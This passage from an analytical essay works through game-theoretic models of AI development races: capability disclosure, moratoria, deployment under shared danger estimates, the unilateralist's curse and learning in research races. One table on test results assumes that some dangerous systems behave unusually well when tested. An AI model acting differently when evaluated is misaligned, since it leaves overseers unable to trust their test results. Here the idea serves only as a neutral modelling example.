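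They illustrate this with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9. In their figure, public information is more dangerous when decisiveness is above about 6, and private information is more dangerous below that. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that revealing capabilities is better unless the race is highly decisive. They suggest this may explain why leading AI laboratories published results on capabilities and still invested in safety.

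Decisiveness is hard to measure, so they look at how confident the participants are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had much better estimates, and the United States was about to spend heavily. For AI, the 2022 draft suggests that a race is more decisive if progress comes from adding computing power to known algorithms, and less decisive if nobody knows which algorithms will work.

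### Does the reversal survive?

The example uses a μ of 1.44, just above the threshold of 1.4395 at enmity 0.9. At infinite decisiveness, the risk is therefore about 49.5 per cent under both regimes, with a difference of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A small error in either curve can change which regime looks safer.

The private curve contains an error because it comes from the approximate formula discussed in the previous section. In the earlier example, the two states have practically the same capability, so they learn nothing from disclosure and the risk can't change. But the formula overstates the private risk by 12 percentage points, so disclosure would appear to reduce the risk by that amount.

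A race with only two levels of capability can be solved without the formula. Keep decisiveness at 5 and enmity at 1, and let each state have a capability of either 0.2 or 0.8, independently and with equal probability. At enmity 1, a state's best safety level is its chance of winning divided by the rate at which a cut in safety raises that chance. Applying this to every type gives the expected safety of the winner:

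| Race | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Both weak | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| One of each | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Disclosure raises the chance of disaster from 46 to 51 per cent, even though decisiveness is below 6. Most of the harm comes from races between two strong states. Under private information, each thinks its rival may be weak and that it can take some care. Once both learn that they are equally strong, they reduce their level of care from 0.65 to 0.40. Disclosure helps two weak states, but the benefit is much smaller.

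The same thing happens in the original example. The "formula" and "public" columns below show the risks implied by the expected safety that the 2022 draft reports at decisiveness 4 and 7. (The draft's proof states an enmity of 0.2, but its public figures match 0.9, the value in its graph.) The values in the "direct" column are approximate because they come from solving the private race numerically with five representative capabilities in place of the whole range.

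| Decisiveness | No information | Private, formula | Private, direct | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| Infinite | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

At decisiveness 4, private information is more dangerous than public information under the formula, but safer under the direct solution. The published reversal in this example therefore comes from the approximation rather than from the race the article describes.

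Decisiveness can still change whether public or private information is safer, but sometimes in the opposite direction, with the more decisive race favouring disclosure. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 0.5, public information is clearly safer when the higher score always wins (67 per cent, against 78 per cent for private). At decisiveness 8, private information is slightly safer in a direct solution (41 per cent, against 43 per cent for public).

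In these examples, luck makes the race safer under all three regimes, as the argument claims. But the advice to disclose early, while progress is uncertain, and conceal late doesn't hold as a general rule. In their summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues also support their account with history. They sort four technology races by whether capabilities were private or public and by whether the gap between the leader and the laggard was large or small:

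| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | South African nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, described in the previous section, the United States built faster because it wrongly believed that it was behind. The Soviet Union had exaggerated its strength. Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But by their own dates, most of the build-up came after the United States discovered its mistake in 1961. It had only 40 missiles then, and more than 1,000 by 1965.

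The article uses the space race as its example of a close public contest. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The programme then sped up, and after a failed test in December, the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958. This fits the prediction that a state hurries when it learns that a rival is close. The article concedes in a note that the space race was probably less risky overall than many other technology races.

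South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had made five more by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, so they did not respond with programmes of their own. The case shows that secrecy can keep rivals from reacting, but it is weaker evidence of how careful South Africa was. It is also debatable whether six weapons brought South Africa close to any of the leading nuclear states.

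Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have not tried to catch up, including some that could build weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil. But being far behind is not the only possible explanation for their restraint, because the treaty also offers them civilian technology and a weapons programme would risk retaliation.

The model also gives a different reason for safety in this last case, which is that the laggard never gets to use the technology. A laggard that knows it is hopelessly behind isn't careful in the model. When the higher score always wins, its safety is at most 1 − e, which is 0.1 at enmity 0.9.

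With one case in each cell, any other difference between the cases could explain the pattern. The other three cases are weak evidence for the same reasons as the missile race. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate the model, and the cases provide little information about lost precautions. A real test would need a set of technology races chosen without regard to their outcomes, with separate measures of what each side knew, how close the sides were and which safety precautions they dropped.

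### A race with the option to pause

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar contest to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to pause, with safety 1, or race, with safety 0.85. Both know the size of the lead. A safe win is worth 1, and in a disaster each state loses C, which can be more than 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and plays the same role as enmity.

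The chance of winning has the same logistic form as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with *technological uncertainty* σ in place of decisiveness, so that m = 1/σ. One of the states always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formulas, so σ measures how much luck affects which one does, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

For two equally capable states with W = 1, their formulas give these thresholds:

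| Uncertainty σ | Decisiveness 1/σ | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Below the first threshold, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds, it is an equilibrium for both to race and also for both to pause, so the outcome depends on trust. Above the second, both pause, which they call Safe Harmony. Doubling the uncertainty lowers both thresholds, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. A more even chance of winning supports restraint for the same reason that equal rivals in the earlier race choose more safety as decisiveness falls.

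When one state is ahead, a fourth outcome appears, called Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Suppose σ is 0.1, W is 1, C is 3 and the lead is 0.3. If both states paused, the laggard would win only 5 per cent of the time. Racing raises its chance to 18 per cent, a gain it considers worth the danger. The frontrunner pauses anyway, and the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent.

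Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the lead to future work, but they conjecture that it would make a moratorium stable in more cases. Extending their example gives one such case. Suppose one state has a lead of 0.3 but neither knows which. If both pause, each expects to win half the time. Racing would raise a state's chance of winning only to 59 per cent, while risking a disaster three times as bad as a win is good. Each state then does best to pause whatever the other does, and the chance of disaster is zero. If both knew which was ahead, they would no longer both pause.

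Roussel and colleagues compare public information with a case in which neither state knows its position, much like the comparison of public and no information in the original race. Their comparison doesn't show what happens when each state knows its own capability but has to guess its rival's. They also assume that the states choose only once. In a longer race, a state might hold back on condition that its rival does the same, but only if it can see what the rival is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models such a longer race and assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a deployment lag.

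## What monotone strategies settle about disclosure, and what they do not

In the solved race under private information, a developer's score always rises with its capability. Disclosure makes some versions of this race safer and others more dangerous, so knowing that strategies are monotone is not enough to tell which effect disclosure will have. Monotonicity is more useful for predicting how developers respond to a single piece of news about a rival. A disclosure rule is harder to assess because a government has to adopt it before anyone knows what it will reveal.

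### One piece of news

Suppose a developer thinks that its rival's capability is low, medium or high with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent, and a report changes these to 10, 40 and 50 per cent. The new beliefs *first-order stochastically dominate* the old ones, meaning that the chance that the rival is at or above any given level of capability is at least as high as before. If the report instead shows that the rival's capability is definitely medium, neither set of beliefs dominates the other, because the chance of at least medium capability rises from 70 to 100 per cent but the chance of high capability falls from 30 per cent to zero.

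*Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities* covers news of the first kind. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, gives three conditions for its result:

- A player's payoff is supermodular in its own actions, if it has several, and a rival's higher action never reduces the gain from raising one's own.
- A higher type, whether one's own or a rival's, never reduces that gain either.
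- A player with a higher type has beliefs about its rivals' types that dominate those of a player with a lower type. Affiliated types guarantee this.

The game then has a greatest and a least equilibrium, both in monotone strategies. Both equilibria rise when beliefs shift upwards. One can find them by starting from the highest or lowest possible strategies and repeatedly taking best replies. Unlike Athey's theorem, the result does not require an atomless distribution of types.

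A small example shows how the news works. Let a developer's corner-cutting be

a_i = k + t_i + γ × (the a_j it expects from its rival),

where k sets the general level and t_i is the developer's type, a private reason for cutting corners. In the solved race, where weak developers cut more corners, a high t would mean low capability. Actions are complements if γ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. A payoff of a_i(k + t_i + γa_j) − a_i²/2 produces this rule.

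Suppose each developer's type t_i is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of its rival's, and k is set so that average corner-cutting is 2. Under private information, each developer expects its rival's corner-cutting to average 2 and chooses 2 + t_i, which is 1 or 3.

Now suppose both developers learn that the second one's type is 1. If γ is 0.5, the first developer expects its rival to cut 3 units instead of 2, so it adds 0.5 to its corner-cutting. The second anticipates this and adds 0.25, the first responds to that, and so on. In the end, the first developer cuts 0.67 units more than before and the second cuts 0.33 more. If γ is −0.5, the first cuts 0.67 units less and the second cuts 0.33 more.

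With complements, both developers move up, so total corner-cutting must rise. With substitutes, they move in opposite directions, and the total depends on which developer moves more. Here it falls, but it would rise if the second developer reacted more than one for one to its rival. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) explains that reversing the order of one player's actions extends the theorem to two-player games with substitutes. The theorem then predicts the direction of each developer's response, but not of the total.

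The theorem also covers only the greatest and least equilibria. The earlier game with private benefits from safety had a middle equilibrium in which developers chose safety if their benefit was above about 0.21. If each developer comes to believe that its rival's benefit is 0.1 higher than it had thought, this cutoff rises to about 0.32, so fewer types choose safety even though each developer expects its rival to value safety more. Vives and Vravosinos cite Echenique's result that equilibria are unstable if they move, as this one does, in the opposite direction to the one the theorem gives. If developers start at the old cutoff and adjust to one another, they move towards universal safety.

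### Good news and bad news

If the chance of a high-capability rival is 30 per cent, a disclosure rule will reveal one 30 per cent of the time. Beliefs after disclosure are therefore the same, on average, as beliefs before it. Since the rule does not shift beliefs upwards on average, the theorem about upward shifts does not establish its average effect.

In a single race, disclosure also informs both developers at once. The theorem applies if both types are high, because both sets of beliefs then shift upwards, but not if one is high and the other low, because the beliefs then shift in opposite directions.

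The linear example can be solved for every case. Total corner-cutting is

2k/(1 − γ) + t_1 + t_2

under private information, and

2k/(1 − γ) + (t_1 + t_2)/(1 − γ)

under public information. The average total is the same in both regimes. But disclosure multiplies every departure from that average by 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 0.67 when γ is −0.5. If types have variance σ², the variance of the total is 2σ² under private information. Under public information, it is 8σ² with these complements and about 0.89σ² with these substitutes.

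Whether the extra variance is dangerous depends on how the risk of disaster changes with total corner-cutting, A. If the risk is A² per cent, it is *convex*, meaning each further unit of corner-cutting adds more risk than the last. This could happen if safeguards back one another up, so that a disaster requires several to fail. If each unit instead has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the risk is 1 − 0.8^A. This is *concave*, meaning each further unit adds less risk than the last, because a disaster may already have happened.

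| | Private | Public, γ = 0.5 | Public, γ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if both types are low (25% of races) | 2 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Total if one is low and one high (50%) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total if both types are high (25%) | 6 | 8 | 5.33 |
| Average risk, convex | 18.0% | 24.0% | 16.9% |
| Average risk, concave | 57.0% | 50.3% | 58.1% |

When risk is convex, disclosure raises it under complements and lowers it under substitutes. When risk is concave, both effects reverse. These results hold for any convex or concave risk measure that depends only on the total. In all three columns, however, a developer's corner-cutting rises with its own type, by 1 unit per unit of type under private information and by 1.33 under public information for either value of γ.

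If risk were proportional to the total, the effects of good and bad news would cancel out, and disclosure would not change the average risk. In the solved race, private and public information similarly give the same average risk when enmity is 1 and capabilities are low enough that the cap on safety never matters.

Suppose that disaster is certain if total corner-cutting exceeds a tipping point and impossible otherwise, and that actions are complements with γ at 0.5. Disclosure in this case is a gamble, which is a bad idea if the field is safe on average but a good one if disaster is otherwise certain. If the tipping point is 7, disaster never happens under private information but happens a quarter of the time under public information. If the tipping point is 1, disaster is certain under private information, and disclosure averts it a quarter of the time.

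When complements are strong, disclosure can also change the number of equilibria. In an example from Vives, many agents decide whether to adopt a technology, and each knows its own cost of adopting. The benefit rises from 0 to 1 with the share of agents that adopt. If costs are almost perfectly correlated, the only equilibrium is for agents to adopt when their cost is below about one half. If costs are identical and everyone knows it, then for any cost between 0 and 1 there is one equilibrium in which everyone adopts and another in which no one does. Once disclosure removes the last uncertainty, the outcome therefore depends on what agents expect of one another, and the average effect of disclosure is undefined until the modeller specifies which equilibrium they reach.

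### When better information moves the average

Disclosure left average corner-cutting unchanged in the earlier example because the responses were linear. Suppose instead that a developer chooses corner-cutting of 4p², where p is the probability it assigns to its rival being strong. If news moves p from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, average corner-cutting rises from 1 to 1.64. If the developer instead chooses 4√p, the same news lowers the average from 2.83 to 2.53. Both responses increase with p, so monotonicity alone does not determine whether disclosure raises or lowers average corner-cutting.

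Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2022), in *Bayesian comparative statics*, prove a general version of this for a class of games with complements. Each player is uncertain about a state, such as its own costs, and receives a signal about it. They call a signal better if it is more closely correlated with the state. Better signals spread out the players' equilibrium actions.

Better signals raise the average action if the marginal payoff (the gain from a slightly higher action) is convex in each player's action and the complementarities grow stronger at higher actions. They lower it if the marginal payoff is concave and the complementarities grow weaker. Quadratic payoffs, like those in the linear example, satisfy both sets of conditions, so better signals spread actions out without changing the average.

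One example is a joint project whose probability of success is the product of everyone's efforts. Better information about what success is worth to each participant makes efforts more varied and higher on average. A safety programme that fails unless every developer does its part might work similarly.

Giving one player better information can also make the other players' actions more variable. The better-informed player varies its actions more. If states are correlated, its rivals can predict those actions more easily, and they respond to the wider range because actions are complements. A government that gave one developer a better way to measure its own systems could therefore make the other developers' behaviour more variable.

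Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno also work out when an outsider should inform the players. Suppose a regulator cares only about risk, which rises with total corner-cutting. If risk is convex and better signals don't lower average corner-cutting, the regulator should provide as little information as possible. If risk is concave and better signals don't raise the average, it should provide as much as possible. In the remaining cases, changes in the spread and average of corner-cutting push risk in opposite directions, and their result gives no general answer.

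These results do not apply directly to a rule that reveals developers' capabilities to their rivals, because Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno assume that players cannot directly learn their rivals' states or signals. Their comparison is closer to the step from no information to private information. In the solved race, with two developers, enmity 1 and μ = 1, every developer chooses safety of 0.5 under no information, while under private information safety ranges from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25. This race lies outside their class of games because safety choices in it can be substitutes, but it shows how much average safety can change when developers learn their own capabilities.

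### Moving together or moving apart

Total corner-cutting also does not measure how much the two developers' levels of corner-cutting differ. In the linear example, the gap between those levels is t_1 − t_2 under private information and (t_1 − t_2)/(1 + γ) under public information. Disclosure shrinks the gap by a third when γ is 0.5 and doubles it when γ is −0.5.

This matters if the danger comes from whichever developer cuts more corners. That developer's average corner-cutting is 2.5 under private information. Disclosure lowers it to 2.33 with complements and raises it to 3 with substitutes. If risk is proportional to this average, disclosure reduces risk under complements and increases it under substitutes, the reverse of the result when risk was convex in total corner-cutting. Whether disclosure helps therefore depends on whose corner-cutting causes disasters as well as on the curvature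 of risk.

*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) studies the same tension in an economy with many small agents. All want to know one underlying fact, such as how profitable a new sector will be. Each agent sees a private signal and a public one, and its best action also depends on the average action of the others. Agents rely more on public information when their actions are strategic complements, because it better predicts what the others will do, and more on their private signals when their actions are strategic substitutes.

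Suppose that public and private information are equally precise. Their formulas then give the following, with the variances measured relative to the case in which agents don't respond to one another:

| Response to a one-unit rise in the average action | Weight on public information | Variance of the error everyone shares | Variance between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
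| −0.5 | 40% | 0.64 | 1.44 |

Angeletos and Pavan warn against treating the larger shared error as a reason to withhold public information. In a model where one agent's investment raises the return on everyone else's, this makes investment more volatile, but better public information always raises welfare. In a model by Morris and Shin, agents gain from matching one another but society does not, and better public information can reduce welfare. Agents respond to information in the same way in both models, so an observer who knew only their strategies could not tell whether disclosure raised welfare.

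An AI race belongs with the economies they call inefficient even under complete information, since developers who know everything may still cut too many corners. In such economies, information of any kind can do harm. In a simplified version of one of their examples, each agent chooses an amount k of some activity, receives θk − k²/2, and loses λθ for each unit of the average activity. Here θ is uncertain, and λ measures how much agents harm one another. In a race, θ might be the value of what a developer can take from its rivals by moving faster.

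Let θ be 0 or 2 with equal probability. Without information, every agent chooses 1. With full information, every agent chooses 0 when θ is 0 and 2 when θ is 2. Information raises the average payoff from 0.2 to 0.4 if λ is 0.3, but lowers it from −0.3 to −0.6 if λ is 0.8. Informed agents are most active when θ is high, which is also when their activity harms others most. Actions in this example are neither complements nor substitutes, and agents choose higher actions when their information indicates a higher θ, whatever the value of λ.

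Whether better public information helps or hurts can also depend on whose benefits are counted. Angeletos and Pavan judge information by firms' total profits. By that measure, better public information always helps firms that compete on price, whose actions are complements. It can hurt firms that compete on quantity, whose actions are substitutes, but only if they respond more than one for one to the average quantity. Customers might rank the same policies differently from firms, and in an AI race the public might rank them differently from developers.

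The analogy with AI races has limits. In this model, the public signal is about a fact that matters to everyone, while under a capability rule developers learn about each other. The model also has many small agents and quadratic payoffs, whereas a race may have two or three large developers. Finally, Angeletos and Pavan assume that society never gains from a gamble, which excludes cases like the doomed field with a tipping point of 1.

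### When a developer speeds up or gives up

In the analysis so far, a stronger reason for the rival to cut corners always moves a developer's own corner-cutting in one direction. In a real race, a developer might speed up if it learns that a rival is close, but give up if it learns that the rival is far ahead.

Suppose that two developers spend money on speed and that each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. Winning is worth 1 to a weak developer and 4 to a strong one, each is weak or strong with equal probability, and neither recovers what it spends. The equilibrium spending levels are:

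| | Rival's strength unknown | Rival known to be weak | Rival known to be strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak developer | 0.205 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Strong developer | 0.82 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

In the last two columns, the rival also knows the developer's strength. Strong developers spend more than weak ones in every column, so strategies are monotone in a developer's own type. But when developers learn that their rival is strong, strong ones spend more and weak ones spend less. Extra spending changes the odds most when the rivals are evenly matched. Once a rival is far ahead, a weak developer gains too little from another unit of spending to justify its cost.

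Even a single developer's best reply can rise and then fall as its rival spends more. A weak developer's best reply is to spend 0.16 if its rival spends 0.04, 0.25 if its rival spends 0.25, 0.16 again if its rival spends 0.64, and nothing if its rival spends 1 or more. Reversing the order of the rival's actions doesn't make the response monotone, because it would still rise and then fall.

In this contest, the curvature of risk no longer determines the sign of disclosure. Average total spending is 1.025 in both regimes, but the individual totals change in an uneven way:

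| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak (25% of races) | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| One of each (50%) | 1.025 | 0.80 |
| Both strong (25%) | 1.64 | 2.00 |

Disclosure raises both the highest and the lowest total spending, so it neither simply spreads the totals out nor draws them together. Suppose that total spending is harmless up to 0.8 and that each further unit adds 50 percentage points of risk. Disclosure then lowers the average risk from 16.1 to 15 per cent. If spending is harmless up to 1.2 instead, disclosure raises the average risk from 5.5 to 10 per cent. Risk is convex in total spending in both cases, so convexity alone does not determine whether disclosure raises or lowers risk.

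The solved race also has responses that change direction when enmity is below 1. With public capabilities and a race in which the higher score almost always wins, a developer of capability 1 facing enmity of 0.5 chooses approximately these safety levels:

| Rival's capability | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own safety | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The developer is most reckless against an equally capable rival. As the rival pulls ahead, the rival can be more careful, so the developer has less reason to take risks to stop it from winning. At enmity 1, the rival's extra care does not make losing any better for the developer, so the developer stays at zero safety however far behind it falls. Whether a lagging developer keeps taking risks to win therefore depends partly on how much rivals mind losing to each other.

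Economists have often modelled races as games with complements. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (1990) includes arms races and competition in research and development among its examples, and Vives adds patent races. These models suit races in which each side always responds to more effort by increasing its own. But Vives and Vravosinos note that best responses in many games are not monotone. They add that a modeller who already knew a game's equilibria could usually reorder the actions to make it a game of complements, though this is of little practical use.

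There is little evidence on which case applies to AI developers. In the experiment on idealised AI races, players tended to match a rival's recklessness, which suggests complements, but few of them could have fallen hopelessly behind in the first rounds. Vives and Vravosinos also cite a study by Amiti and colleagues, which found that large Belgian manufacturers responded strongly to their competitors' prices while small ones did not respond at all. If AI developers differ as much, an estimate from the leading laboratories would be a poor guide to how smaller ones would react to the same disclosure.

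## When the private information is about danger

In the solved race, each developer's private information is about its own capability. Developers may also have private information about the technology, such as test results that suggest how dangerous it is. If the danger is common to all of them, one developer's results are useful to the others, and its decision to deploy or hold back reveals part of what it found.

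### A deployment game

Suppose two developers have built the same kind of system, which is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each runs its own tests and then decides whether to deploy, without seeing the other's decision. A developer that deploys a safe system gains 1, whether or not its rival deploys too. If the system is dangerous, deployment by one or both developers causes a disaster in which each loses 4.

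A developer's type is now x, the probability of danger it estimates after testing. Suppose a dangerous system produces an estimate below x with probability x², and a safe one with probability 1 − (1 − x)². These estimates are accurate on average, so 30 per cent of the systems a developer rates at 0.3 are dangerous. Conditional on the true state, the two developers' errors are independent.

Holding back counts as the higher action, so a monotone strategy is again a cutoff, and the developer deploys if its estimate is below it. Let h be the chance that the rival holds back when the system is dangerous. The gain from deploying is then

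(1 − x) − 4xh,

because a developer's own deployment makes a disaster happen only if its rival would have held back. The independence of errors means that h does not depend on x. The gain therefore falls as x rises, whatever the rival does, and single crossing holds.

If the rival uses a cutoff c, then h is 1 − c². When both use c, a developer whose estimate is exactly c must be indifferent, so

1 − c = 4c(1 − c²).

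One solution is c = 0.207, close to the cutoff of 0.2 that a developer with no rival would use. The other is c = 1, where both developers deploy regardless of their test results.

### When cutoffs fail

The argument requires estimates that are affiliated with the true danger, so that a more alarming result is always stronger evidence of danger. Raw test scores may not have this property. Suppose that some dangerous systems behave unusually well when they are being tested, and that tests give these results:

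| Alarm raised by the test | Safe systems | Dangerous systems | Chance of danger given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 40% | 57% |
| Medium | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| High | 10% | 50% | 83% |

A developer should deploy after a medium result but not after a low one, so no cutoff on the raw score gives the right decisions. Ranking the results by the danger they imply solves the problem in this case. With more than two possible levels of danger, there may be no ranking that works.

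Single crossing can also fail because a rival's deployment changes the payoffs. Suppose the market has room for only one safe system, so a second deployer loses 0.5 if the first system is safe. If the first system is dangerous, a second can help contain it, which saves the second developer 2. Against a rival that always deploys, a developer who estimates the probability of danger at x gains 2.5x − 0.5 from deploying. It therefore deploys only if x is above 0.2, so the most worried types are the ones that deploy.

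### When the signal stops mattering

In the equilibrium with a cutoff of 1, each developer reasons that its rival will cause any disaster anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to artificial general intelligence, calls a similar result the "cancellation effect". The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a player delays or deploys, because the player suffers it either way. However, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss.

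With two developers, this equilibrium is fragile. If each expects the other to hold back only at estimates above 0.9, its best cutoff is 0.57. The best response to that cutoff is 0.27, and further best responses approach 0.207. With five developers, the equilibrium is much more robust. If each expects the others to hold back only at estimates above 0.7, there is only a 7 per cent chance that all four would hold back a dangerous system. Its best cutoff is then 0.79, and further best responses move towards 1.

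*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment. Suppose that whoever deploys a dangerous system in the deployment game must pay a further 1. Even a developer whose rival is certain to deploy then deploys only if its estimate is below 0.5, so its test results affect its decision again.

### The most optimistic developer goes first

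When several developers hold different estimates of the danger, the developer that deploys tends to be the one with the lowest estimate, which is more likely than the others to be too low. Auction theorists call this the *winner's curse*. When bidders estimate the value of the same object, the bidder with the highest estimate wins and tends to overpay.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, describe the same effect among agents who care only about the common good. Any one of them can take some initiative, such as publishing dangerous research, and each acts if it judges the initiative to be worthwhile. If each of N agents independently misjudges a harmful initiative as good with probability p, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

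1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. With twenty developers, it is 88 per cent. If all the developers relied on the same test, the chance would stay at 10 per cent.

The remedy in auctions is to bid less than one's own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that, similarly, an agent should ask before acting what the initiative would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. In the deployment game, suppose a developer's estimate of the danger is 0.2 and its rival uses a cutoff of 0.2. The developer should raise its estimate to 0.27 if the rival holds back, or to 0.56 if four such rivals do.

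Agents can allow for this without communicating. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the value of the initiative and the errors in judging it both follow a standard normal distribution. An agent on its own should act if its estimate of the value is above 0. The threshold for each agent rises to 0.54 when there are two agents and to 1 when there are four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt people can usually make such calculations, so they also suggest deferring to laws or institutions.

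In a race, understanding the curse may not be enough to make developers more cautious. If both developers received the gain of 1 from a safe system when either deployed, the equilibrium cutoff in the deployment game would fall from 0.2 to 0.155. But when each developer earns its own profit, the cutoff is 0.207. Each still knows that a rival's restraint is bad news, but it also earns its profit when the rival deploys too, and in those cases its own deployment adds nothing to the damage.

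*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, argues that unilateral action has mostly been beneficial and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle. This is compatible with the curse, because having more independent decision-makers makes it more likely both that someone releases a harmful technology and that someone releases a useful one. With a cutoff of 0.2, one developer deploys a safe system 36 per cent of the time, while at least one of two does so 59 per cent of the time.

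### Learning from a rival that quits

Developers choose simultaneously in the deployment game, but in a longer race they can watch one another and draw conclusions. Economists have studied this kind of learning mostly where competitors have private information about whether an invention is feasible. Feasibility, like danger, is the same for all competitors.

Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, model two firms that pay a running cost to stay in a winner-take-all research race. Neither knows how promising the project is, but each receives a private signal at the start. After that, each firm sees only whether anyone has succeeded and whether its rival is still in the race. A firm that quits cannot return. As time passes without success, both firms become more pessimistic.

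If good signals are good news for both firms, failure is bad news, and beliefs do not change too abruptly, there is an equilibrium in which firms with better signals stay strictly longer. The date on which a firm quits therefore reveals its signal exactly.

This leads to what Moscarini and Squintani call the *survivor's curse*. Suppose a firm plans to quit in month 20 if its rival is still there. While the rival stays, the firm assumes that the rival's signal is at least good enough to justify staying, and probably better. If the rival then quits in month 19, the firm learns that the signal was only just good enough, so it quits at once and regrets not leaving earlier. The opposite case is the *quitter's curse*, in which a firm leaves and then sees its better-informed rival carry on.

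With public signals, firms that differ in costs or efficiency almost never quit together, and the more efficient one stays longer. With private signals, they may quit at the same time. Moscarini and Squintani therefore suggest that simultaneous exits by unlike firms are a sign of private information. They mention the "fifth generation" computer projects, which teams in Japan, the United States and Europe began in the 1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s. But they report that the few machines built had failed commercially, and this public failure might explain the exits without any private information.

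Publishing the signals can increase or decrease the total amount of research. When the survivor's curse occurs, the firms together spend longer in the race than they would with public signals. In Moscarini and Squintani's worked example, they spend less time in total than with public signals if the more efficient firm quits first and the other carries on for a while. An earlier version, Moscarini and Squintani (2007), concludes that pessimistic firms leave too soon, so there is too little research if society is impatient enough. If the invention is dangerous, everyone else may welcome less research than would be best for the firms.

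### When the better-informed firm does worse

Awaya and Krishna (2021), in *Startups and Upstarts*, study a race between an established firm and a startup that differ only in how well they can judge whether an innovation is feasible. The established firm's signal is more accurate, yet there is an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often and earns more. If the established firm's informational advantage is large enough, this is the only equilibrium outcome.

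Suppose the innovation is feasible half the time, and research stops being worthwhile once the chance of feasibility falls to 20 per cent. The established firm's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and the startup's 60 per cent. An established firm with a bad signal puts the chance of feasibility at 20 per cent and stays out. A startup with a good signal sees this and lowers its own estimate to 27 per cent, which is still high enough to continue alone. In all other cases, the two firms are equally likely to win. Overall, the startup wins 20.75 per cent of the time and the established firm 18.75 per cent.

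The established firm could also learn from the startup, but the startup's signal is too poor to be worth waiting for, so the startup gains more from watching. When Awaya and Krishna assume that firms cannot see each other quit, the better-informed firm once again earns more. Even in the original race, each firm gains from improving its own signal, so the result gives no reason to stay ignorant.

If both signals were public in this example, the two firms would share the research when only the startup was optimistic. Each would then win 19.75 per cent of the time. The total chance of success would not change, but success would come sooner with two firms searching instead of one. In other cases, private signals keep two pessimistic firms in the race too long, and making the signals public reduces the chance of success. Disclosure could therefore make a dangerous invention less likely to arrive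 at all, but bring it sooner if it does arrive.

The analogy with danger is limited because the two games differ in whom a mistake harms. A firm that is too optimistic in this race mostly wastes its own money. In the deployment game, an established developer that sees warning signs and withdraws may leave the decision to a rival with worse tests, and the rival's mistake harms both developers.

### What pooling the estimates does

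Suppose a rule makes the two developers in the deployment game publish their estimates. Since their errors are independent and the prior probability of danger was 0.5, they can combine the estimates by multiplying the odds. Estimates of 0.1 and 0.8 correspond to odds of 1 to 9 and 4 to 1, which multiply to 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31. The optimistic developer would have deployed on its own estimate but now holds back.

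The pooled estimate of danger can also be lower than either developer's own. If each developer's estimate is 0.3, neither deploys when the estimates are private. If they share their estimates, the pooled estimate is 0.16, because two independent tests have each found some evidence of safety, and both deploy.

If both developers deploy whenever the pooled estimate is below 0.2, the results are:

| | Disaster if the system is dangerous | Deployment if the system is safe |
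|---|---|---|
| Private, each uses a cutoff of 0.2 | 7.8% | 59.0% |
| Private, each keeps its own profit (cutoff 0.207) | 8.4% | 60.5% |
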